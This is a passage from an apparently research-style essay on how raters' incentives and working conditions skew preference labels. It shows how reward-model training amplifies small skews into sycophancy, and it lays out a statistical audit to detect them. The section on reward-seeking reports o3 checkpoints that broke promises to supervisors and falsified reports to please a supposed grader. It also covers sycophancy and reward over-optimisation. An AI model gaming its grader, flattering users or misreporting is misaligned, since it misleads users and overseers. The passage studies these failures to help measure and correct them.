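Raters may not care which answer wins, but being paid per comparison gives them a reason to rush. Suppose a rater earns $1 per comparison and needs six minutes to check two long answers properly, or one minute to skim them. She earns $10 an hour by checking and $60 by skimming. When she skims, she sees an answer's length, layout and tone, but not a wrong date in its fourth paragraph. If many raters skim, they will rely on the same visible traits, and their mistakes will favor the same kinds of answers.

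Researchers have yet to show that paying for speed does this to preference labels, but a related experiment supports the idea that people avoid extra effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked what they believed were AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, so paying for quality may not undo the damage. Attitudes mattered more, as people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

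Quality checks can create a bias of their own. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter of two answers but expects 60% of her colleagues to choose the longer one. If the company pays her for matching the majority, she should choose the longer one too. If everyone reasons this way, the company sees unanimous agreement even though the raters' actual preferences were split 60–40. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people review the same AI suggestions, their agreement may similarly overstate the quality of the labels, because the suggestions influenced all of them.

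Companies can instead reward accuracy by mixing in test items with known answers, but the choice of test items can change how people judge the other items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants looked for cancerous "blast" cells in images of white blood cells. A third of the images were test items, on which participants received feedback and which determined the prizes.

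Blast cells appeared in 20% of the test items for some participants and 50% for others, but in only 20% of the remaining images in every version of the experiment. Participants who saw few blast cells in the test items became reluctant to report them. They missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the remaining images but raised false alarms on only about 10–15% of the healthy cells. With balanced test items, participants missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were closer. Psychologists call this pattern the prevalence effect.

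Preference labelling could have a similar problem. If the longer answer is correct in most of a company's test pairs, raters might learn to pick longer answers in other pairs too. This is a conjecture, because Epping and colleagues studied images with a right answer rather than preferences between responses.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stressful work changes what raters prefer. They expect strained raters to favour responses that acknowledge emotions immediately, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain could come from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive material, or from comparing answers to prompts about self-harm and abuse.

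The effect could be widespread if many raters work for the same vendor under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and that judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

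The hypothesis remains untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their case would weaken if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions. Warm, validating responses could also have other causes, such as a company's deliberate design choices.

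### Falling error and rising skew in the same labels

To show the full pattern, a study would have to find that human judgments both reduce error and add a consistent bias in the same set of labels. The nearest evidence comes from tasks with known answers. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a computer's suggested labels made more systematic errors, while people who labelled from scratch made more random ones.

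Epping and colleagues pooled nine people's answers for each image, which reduced the error but left most of the remaining mistakes in the same direction. The table applies their approximate error rates to the 750 images without known answers, of which 150 showed blast cells. It uses yes-or-no answers from the version with few blast cells among the test items.

| | One person | Majority of nine people |
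|---|---|---|
| Blast cells missed | about 56 | about 42 |
| False alarms | about 75 | at most about 18 |
| Total errors | about 131 | at most about 60 |
| Blast cells reported, compared with the true 150 | about 19 too many | at least 24 too few |

Pooling cut errors by more than half, but the share that were misses rose from under half to at least 70%. One person's random false alarms had roughly offset the misses in the total count. Once pooling removed most of the false alarms, the shared reluctance to report blast cells became visible. The figures for one person use the middle of each reported range, and the excess of 19 could be anywhere between 0 and about 38. The bias in the total count changed direction, but with a range that wide, it is uncertain whether the bias also grew.

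Pooling judgments can increase error when a shared bias is strong enough. In an earlier experiment with students, 10% of the images showed blast cells, and individuals missed 51.1% of those images. Majority votes among groups of seven missed even more. If each person has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 48.5% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

For preference labels, the evidence of improvement and the evidence of skew still come from different studies. Researchers don't appear to have measured both effects in the same labels against an independent standard of quality, so the full pattern has not been shown for raters of AI outputs.

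## How training enlarges a small skew in the labels

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, and they choose the agreeing answer 53% of the time. That is only three percentage points above an even split, but a model trained on these labels could end up agreeing with the user 77% of the time. This is because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest instead of copying the raters' choices, and a slightly higher score is enough to make one kind of answer much more common.

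### From 53% of choices to 77% of answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores of the two kinds of answer equals the log-odds of the raters' choice:

score gap = ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12

During training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model is a number λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's probabilities for different answers have moved. A small λ means strong optimisation pressure. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Since agreeing answers score 0.12 higher,

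odds after training = odds before training × exp(0.12/λ)

At λ = 0.1, the odds that an answer agrees with the user rise by a factor of exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If half the starting model's answers agreed with the user, the odds go from 1 to 3.3, so 77% of the trained model's answers agree.

The same factor equals (0.53/0.47)^(1/λ). If 50% of answers have the trait before training, the trained system reproduces the raters' 53% exactly at λ = 1 and exceeds it at any smaller λ. The table gives the share of answers with the trait after training from that starting point.

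| Raters choose the trait | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% | over 99% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99% |

### How realistic the calculation is

The calculation assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that fits them perfectly and, most importantly, training that reaches the exact optimum. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a λ of 0.02 when they trained a model on human labels and 0.1 for a method that learns from labels without a separate reward model, so a λ of 0.1 is not extreme. But they note that the right value depends on the scale of the scores and on when training stops. Their models usually performed best after 40 to 80 of 390 training steps, probably well short of the optimum.

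Training might stop short of the formula's result when scores vary widely. Suppose the scores of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 0.1, the formula implies that training raises the average score by 10 standard deviations, to a level the starting model would practically never reach. A more believable rise of 2 standard deviations corresponds to λ = 0.5, where the trait's share is only 56%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a rise of 2 standard deviations corresponds to λ = 0.1, so the 77% figure is plausible. A small skew therefore grows most on prompts where raters see little difference in quality between the answers.

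The calculation also assumes the trait is unrelated to quality. Suppose agreeing answers are slightly worse, and unbiased raters would choose them 45% of the time, a score gap of −0.20. Adding the skew of 0.12 brings the gap to −0.08. At λ = 0.1, training on the biased labels would reduce agreement from 50% to 31%, while training on unbiased labels would reduce it to 12%. A developer who compared the model before and after training on the biased labels would see an improvement, even though the model still agreed more than twice as often as it should.

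### The condition for a behaviour to increase

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which applies to any behaviour and any set of scores. For a given prompt, if training reaches the optimum,

change in behaviour = Cov(behaviour, exp(score/λ)) / average of exp(score/λ)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when answers with the behaviour tend to carry more weight. This can happen without anyone intending to reward the behaviour, as long as it is overrepresented among the answers that score highly.

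When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately Cov(behaviour, score)/λ. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

p × (1 − p) × (difference in average score) / λ

where p is the starting share of answers with the trait. With p = 0.5, a gap of 0.12 and λ = 1, the change is 0.25 × 0.12, or 3 percentage points, which matches the first column of the table.

The term p × (1 − p) is tiny if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively safe from this amplification, but that holds only under moderate optimization pressure. With the same gap of 0.12, a trait that starts at 1% rises to about 3% at λ = 0.1, but to about 80% at λ = 0.02, where the pressure is stronger.

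### Why a majority for one side isn't enough

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to predict the score gap from the labels. A mixed pair is one where only one response has the trait. The statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the response with the trait. If they choose it 53% of the time in every mixed pair, the statistic is 0.12.

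If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, the statistic equals the difference in average score, and its sign shows which way weak pressure will push the behaviour.

Counting wins can give the wrong sign. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, perhaps because agreeing there would endanger the user. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 in the first group and −4.60 in the second, so the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average score, if raters favor the other response strongly enough in the rare cases where agreement loses.

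A negative statistic gives little protection under strong pressure, however, because the result then depends on the highest scores rather than the average. The lopsided tenth could arise because a few agreeing answers are terrible or because a few corrections are outstanding. The statistic is −0.09 in both cases, but the share of agreeing answers, which starts at 50%, is very different after training.

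| λ | A tenth of agreeing answers are terrible | A tenth of corrections are outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | just under 50% | just under 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | close to 0% |

In the first case, training soon eliminates the terrible answers and leaves the ordinary agreeing ones that raters mildly prefer. In the second, training moves towards the excellent corrections.

The statistic is also less reliable if no single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the statistic is positive but the fitted reward model scores agreement lower on average. They also prove that a positive statistic guarantees a tilt towards agreement if the reward model's predictions are accurate enough. For example, if the true and predicted chances of choosing the agreeing response always lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.12 guarantees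 the tilt only if predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by less than about 1.1 percentage points on average. This limit covers the worst case, and the tilt will often survive larger errors, but nobody can be sure what a real reward model has learned from a skew this small without measuring its scores.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues show that keeping the highest-scoring of N answers changes a behaviour by

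N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except for the very best answers, so selection increases a behaviour that is common among them.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer depends only on how the answers rank. If all answers were equally good and half of them agreed with the user, the highest-scoring of four would agree 94% of the time, even if agreement raised the score only slightly. Differences in quality weaken this effect. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and agreement adds 0.12 to the score, the highest-scoring of 16 answers agrees about 55% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 about 60%.

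### An experiment with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on factual questions with an added user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

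The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than 15 times the size of the smallest. The correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, and a developer who looked only at the overall average could have missed the large minority where the agreeing responses scored higher.

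The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so the experiment shows that a tilt found in one model's responses carries over to another model's. Shapira and colleagues didn't trace the tilt back to the raters, because they started with finished reward models rather than labels. Style may also explain part of the tilt, since the instruction to agree could have produced more encouraging answers and they didn't control for length or tone.

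*AlpacaFarm* provides a rough example of a human preference leading to a larger change in behaviour. People in the study preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters, though some of the extra length may have been useful.

### How random errors can also do harm

Random mistakes in the labels, like the skew, may do damage, even though they should cancel out. *AlpacaFarm* is well-known early evidence of this. Dubois and colleagues built it to test training methods cheaply, using language models in place of human raters. They created 13 simulated raters with different prompts and preferences, then reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

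Models trained on these labels improved at first, but got worse as the researchers pushed their scores higher, which is called over-optimisation. Models trained on real human labels showed it too, but those trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 rater did not. Dubois and colleagues tested each feature of the labels separately and found that the random reversals caused most of the effect. Reversing 25% or 35% of the labels produced over-optimisation, but reversing 17.5% did not.

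Random labeling mistakes can have this effect because a reward model learns from a limited number of labels, and the mistakes in them become fixed errors in its scores. Suppose 1% of answers contain an odd phrase, and a few mistaken labels have taught the reward model to score these answers above all others, although they are poor. If we select the highest-scoring of 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that it contains the phrase. With 100 answers, the chance is 63%. Selecting from more answers improves quality at first by finding better ordinary answers, but eventually it mostly picks poor answers that contain the phrase.

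Once the reward model is finished, a chance error in it affects training exactly as a shared skew would, but more labels would reduce the chance error. If raters are indifferent to a trait, the gap estimated from 280 mixed pairs will typically be about 0.12 away from zero by chance, as large as the gap from the 53% preference. With 28,000 pairs, the typical error falls to 0.012, while a 0.12 gap caused by a shared skew remains.

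*AlpacaFarm* can't settle whether noise or bias does more harm, because the GPT-4 rater that labelled the training data also judged the results, so any bias it had would have counted as an improvement. Human judgments of the results are better evidence. People preferred the starting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. This figure was 43% after training on the noisy simulated labels, 50% after training on the GPT-4 labels, and 55% after training on human labels. The human labels gave the best result despite being noisy themselves. They differed from a majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the simulated labels meant to imitate them.

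Later studies suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model was right on 80% of a standard test's comparisons after the researchers replaced a quarter of its training labels with random ones, and on 76% after they replaced half. Random labels are right half the time by chance, so replacing half the labels reverses about 25% of them, the same share as in *AlpacaFarm*. But a test on fixed answers can miss errors that appear only when a system searches for high scores, and Pan and colleagues warn that reward models memorise mistaken patterns, which the system then exploits.

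In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of people to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on them. They used the smaller models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers and measured the highest true quality reached before over-optimisation set in. This peak grew slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

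The same pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear. A developer with few labels should therefore stop optimising earlier.

Experiments on tasks with right answers compare the two kinds of error more directly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do arithmetic while deliberately corrupting the automatic checker that rewarded them.

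- **Random errors** at moderate rates slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.
- **Rejecting correct answers in a particular format** also only slowed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format.
- **Rewarding any answer that contained "Certainly"** made accuracy level off too early.
- **Rewarding any answer that contained "python"** reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model learned to write something resembling computer code, followed by a made-up result.

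The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and collapse could occur even when few early answers triggered the error. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded from 58 studies of imperfect checkers that the structure of the errors mattered more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they also lowered final accuracy when training had a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

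These results don't contradict *AlpacaFarm*. Egashira and colleagues drew new random errors for each new answer, so the errors could cancel out during training. In *AlpacaFarm*, the random errors entered the labels once, and the resulting mistakes in the reward model affected every answer it scored. Training on human preference labels usually works as it did in *AlpacaFarm*. The arithmetic experiments also exaggerate the effect of a skew, since a checker that always rewards a word is far more biased than raters who prefer a trait 53% of the time.

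### When a model learns what its grader wants

In the 53% calculation, the model agrees more often only because agreeing answers score higher. A model might also form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on that belief, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

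They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described company leaders who wanted honesty and an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task. For the other, the leaders wanted the task finished and the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

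| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. On harmless questions of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or company leaders, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate open model, training that rewarded cheating on coding tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

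These findings suggest a second way for a skew in preference data to grow. A model that has learned that raters like agreement might also agree with users in kinds of conversation the labels didn't cover. Measuring the score gap on the original prompts wouldn't reveal this. The behavior could also be hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets the same rewards as one that shares its developer's aims.

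Højmark and colleagues didn't test agreement with users or train on human preference labels. The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. *Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis about when else reward-seeking might emerge. In its simplified mathematical model, more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader works on many more tasks than a narrower habit does.

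## Testing preference data for a directional skew

A reward model that scores agreement too highly may have learned to do so from its raters, but the bias could also have other causes. A developer has to examine the labels to find out. The audit has six steps.

| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List suspected traits | Which traits to measure | Whether any of them affects raters |
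| 2. Count choices in mixed pairs | Whether raters choose responses with the trait more often | Whether those responses are also better |
| 3. Control for quality | Whether the trait predicts choices between responses of equal measured quality | Anything the quality measure misses |
| 4. Build pairs that differ only in the trait | Whether the trait changes raters' choices | Whether the change is a mistake |
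| 5. Check against known answers | Whether raters' mistakes favour the trait | Whether the same is true of questions without known answers |
| 6. Compare raters, vendors, sessions and dates | Whether choices depend on who labels and when | A bias that all raters share all the time |

### Finding traits to test

The auditor can start with traits that raters may favor because of their incentives and working conditions, such as length, layout and agreement. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right about strain, immediate validation is another.

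A list like this leaves out traits that nobody suspects. One way to find them is to use a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which researchers can describe in plain language. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. On a test of common misconceptions, the ten strongest included "negation or disagreement" and "concluding or summarizing statements". *SparseRM* interprets both as signs that the model is judging correctness. An auditor might question the second, since a response can end with a summary and still be wrong.

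Another way is to have a language model read pairs of responses and describe how the winners differ. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to do this for pairs that a reward model had scored. From 50 pairs they identified six suspicious habits:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

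A developer could apply the method to raters by giving the explainer the chosen and rejected responses instead. But He and colleagues used another language model to help decide which traits were unrelated to quality, so a bias in that model could cause the audit to miss a trait.

Automatic searches also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 traits at the 5% level, about five will look skewed even if the raters are unbiased. To guard against this, the auditor can search one half of the data and test the results on the other half, with a stricter threshold. Testing at the 0.05% level takes about 2.4 times as many pairs per trait as testing at the 5% level.

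### Counting choices in mixed pairs

The auditor next needs a rule for deciding whether a response has the trait, and must apply it without knowing which response won. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted tokens to measure length and used a yes-or-no check for list formatting. The auditor then takes the mixed pairs, where only one response has the trait, and counts how often raters chose that response.

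Small skews take many pairs to detect. If raters are indifferent to the trait, the share they choose in n independent pairs will typically differ from 50% by 0.5/√n. With 2,200 pairs, that is about 1.07 percentage points. A test at the 5% level reports a skew when the share is more than 1.96 times this distance from 50%, so the share has to exceed about 52.1%. If the true rate is 53%, it will do so about 80% of the time. For a true share p, the number of pairs that gives this 80% chance is

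n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True share choosing the trait | Independent pairs | Pairs if raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 | about 410,000 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 102,500 |
| 53% | about 2,200 | about 45,500 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 16,400 |
| 60% | about 190 | about 4,100 |

These figures count only mixed pairs. If a quarter of a company's comparisons are mixed, it needs four times as many comparisons.

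The last column matters because raters who work for the same vendor, under the same instructions, tend to make similar choices. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if labels from the same group are no more alike than labels from different groups. For groups of m raters who each give one label, the auditor has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

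With 200 raters per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The test therefore needs about 45,500 pairs instead of 2,200, spread over nearly 230 groups.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose a correlation of 0.1 as an illustration, and note that nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. A value of 0.1 may be too high for many traits. If the correlation comes from groups leaning differently, 0.1 means that the groups' rates of choosing the trait have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. One group might choose the agreeing response 34% of the time and another 66%. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the correlation would be 0.01 and the auditor would need about 6,500 pairs. A developer can estimate the correlation from its own labels by comparing the groups' rates.

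Collecting more labels from the same groups soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, a group provides at most as much information as 10 independent labels, however many it supplies. A developer with five vendors can't learn much about raters in general. It can still learn how those five vendors lean, which may be all it needs if it trains a reward model only on their labels. The smaller sample sizes are more accurate for that purpose.

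### Controlling for quality

Raters may choose responses that agree with the user more often because those responses are better. Consider pairs in which only one response agrees with the user. Suppose the agreeing response is better in 60% of these pairs, and raters choose the better response 80% of the time, whether or not it agrees. They will choose the agreeing response in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the pairs. Compared with an even split, a simple count would suggest a 6-point bias toward agreement, although the raters have none.

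To separate the two effects, the auditor can add quality to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (trait of A − trait of B) + γ × (quality of A − quality of B)

Here γ measures how strongly quality affects the choice, and β measures how strongly the trait affects the choice when quality is equal. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are +1.39 when it is better and −1.39 when it is worse. β is their average, which is zero.

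The regression can also reveal a lean that the count hides. Suppose raters have a real lean of β = 0.12, enough to choose agreeing responses 53% of the time when quality is equal. If the agreeing response is better in only 40% of mixed pairs, they will choose it about 46% of the time overall. The count suggests that they dislike agreement. (Counts can also give the wrong sign for another reason, which the mixed-pair bias statistic addresses.)

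All this depends on a good measure of quality. If the quality scores are wrong in a randomly chosen quarter of pairs, the regression removes only a small part of the false lean in the example of the unbiased raters. The estimate of β is then 0.20 instead of zero, as if the raters chose agreeing responses 55% of the time when quality was equal.

If the same raters also score quality, their bias will raise the scores of responses that agree with the user, and the regression will attribute part of that bias to quality. An AI judge may cause the same problem, since the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic responses far more than people did. Quality scores are better taken from a separate group of experts who check something specific, such as the number of factual errors.

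A preference for one trait can also look like a preference for another. Responses with lists may be longer, for example, so the auditor should include both list use and length in the regression.

### Building pairs that differ only in the trait

An experiment avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor controls how the responses differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate a trait, then rewrite each exaggerated version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other rather than with the original, so any general effect of rewriting would be present in both.

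Rewriting an answer to change one trait can change other things too. In one illustration, an answer about exercise mentions research, while the flattering version praises the user's question and omits the research. A rater who rejects the flattering version may be reacting to the flattery or to the missing research.

The experiment also needs enough pairs. With the 100 pairs per trait that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a lean only if the true rate of choosing one version is about 64% or more. Their finding that people chose the sycophantic version about half the time is therefore compatible with a true rate of 53%.

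To test whether raters favor agreement with the user, the auditor can change the prompt and keep the responses the same. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge opened in 1932 or 1937, and two neutrally worded responses give one date each. Half the raters see a prompt in which the user thinks it was 1932, and the other half see one in which the user thinks it was 1937. If raters choose the 1932 response more often when the user believes it, the user's opinion must have influenced them, because the correct date is the same in both cases. This design also shows that the influence is a mistake, which is harder to show for a trait such as list formatting, because people may prefer lists for being easier to read.

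The auditor should use the company's ordinary raters under their ordinary conditions, because careful volunteers with plenty of time may not show a bias that comes from rushing.

### Running the same experiment on a reward model

*RewardExplainer* applies a similar test to reward models. The explainer compares two responses and proposes a behaviour that might account for the difference in their scores. Another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one.

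He and colleagues first taught the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then trained it to prefer explanations that passed this test. The table gives the share of explanations that passed in both directions, across three reward models.

| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 25–40% |
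| RewardExplainer after training on test results | 38–48% |

If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass both tests. Even the best explainer failed more than half the time, so an auditor shouldn't accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

An explanation that passes the test may describe a good habit, such as rewarding a direct correction, rather than a bias. When one prompt asked why cattle can fly, adding a direct statement that they can't raised the weaker response's score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct opening from the stronger response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

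An edit can also change more than the intended feature. In a response to a question about why waves are always on land, the editing model added a request to clarify which kind of wave the user meant, and the score rose from −4.16 to −1.69. But the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which may account for some of the increase.

The test shows whether the reward model scores responses with the trait higher, but raters may not prefer those responses. The auditor can check by showing raters the same edited pairs. If the reward model scores the trait higher and the raters don't prefer it, the problem probably arose during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a gap for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half of pairs.

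### Checking against known answers

On questions whose answers the developer can verify, such as calculations, programming tasks and historical facts, the auditor can check whether raters' mistakes favour the trait. An unbiased rater should make mistakes equally often whether or not the correct response agrees with the user.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 85% of the time when it is correct and 25% of the time when it is wrong. They make mistakes in 15% of the pairs where it is correct and 25% of the pairs where it is wrong. In the regression, β is the average of the log-odds of 85% and 25%, which are +1.73 and −1.10, or about 0.32. This β is equivalent to choosing the agreeing response 58% of the time when both responses are equally good.

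The auditor needs pairs where the user is right as well as pairs where the user is wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' test with 266 misconceptions, the response that agreed with the user was always wrong, so a rater who chose it might have favoured agreement or might have been bad at recognising false claims. Pairs where the user is right would separate these explanations, because a rater who is merely inaccurate would also reject correct responses that agree.

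Raters shouldn't be able to recognise the test pairs, or they may take more care over them than over the rest of their work. Even if they can't, their skew on factual questions may differ from their skew on advice, where they have less to check and their own values matter more.

### Comparing raters, vendors, sessions and dates

The final comparison tests whether labels depend on who made them and when. If one vendor's raters choose agreeing responses 56% of the time and another's choose them 50% of the time, at least one group may have a lean or interpret the instructions differently, or the first vendor may have received more questions where agreement was appropriate. The developer can rule out the last explanation by randomly assigning pairs from the same pool to the two vendors. Detecting a difference between 50% and 53% takes about 4,400 independent mixed pairs from each vendor, which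 in total is four times as many as testing one group against 50%.

Developers rarely record raters' stress or fatigue, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using indirect signs. Timestamps show how long a rater has worked and how long the breaks were. The share of distressing prompts in recent work gives a rough measure of exposure. Different causes should leave different patterns:

- **Strain from earlier work**, such as content moderation, should affect labels after a rater moves to comparing answers.
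- **Strain from the prompts themselves** should build up during a session as distressing prompts become more frequent.
- **A change in instructions** should affect many raters on the same date.

Responses also change when a company updates the model that writes them, and this could be mistaken for a change in the raters. The company can include the same few hundred pairs in each month's work to tell the two apart. Because these responses stay the same, any change in choices beyond chance must come from the raters, their instructions or their working conditions.

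None of these comparisons can reveal a bias that every rater has at all times, because every group would show the same lean.

### Why high agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias

Companies often check quality by measuring how often raters agree, but raters can agree because they share a bias. Suppose two raters independently judge pairs of equally good responses, and each chooses the longer one with probability s. They will agree with probability s² + (1 − s)².

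| Chance of choosing the longer response | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 50.2% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% |

A 3-point skew barely changes the agreement rate, and a large one raises it. A company that dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority may therefore dismiss the unbiased ones.

Testing a reward model on labels it has not seen can't reveal a bias it learned from its raters if the same raters supplied the test labels. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 53% of the time, a reward model that always favours the longer response will match 53% of their labels on such pairs. A model with no preference for length will match only 50%, so the biased model will get the better result.

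### Biases that reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and it can keep preferences from that training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

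Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built from Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

These ten reward models had different developers and training data, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through a run on about 77,000 pairs. In further experiments, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Because the labels were identical, raters can't have caused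 these differences.

Two publicly available reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, so it is less certain how strongly inherited values affect the scores of full responses.

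Developers can use the same design to investigate a tilt, by training reward models built from different language models on the same labels. If the reward models score a trait differently, the choice of language model explains the difference. If they all reward the trait, the labels are a more likely cause, but the language models may have picked up the same tilt from similar text. Developers can then retrain one of the reward models without the mixed pairs. If the tilt barely changes, the raters' choices in those pairs probably weren't the main cause.

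Counts and experiments on the raters' own choices avoid this problem, because a reward model can't affect labels that people made before it existed. The developer must confirm that people made the labels, though. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o both wrote responses and rated comparisons for Tülu 3, a family of open models, so a skew in those ratings could come from GPT-4o.

### When a bias and a preference produce the same labels

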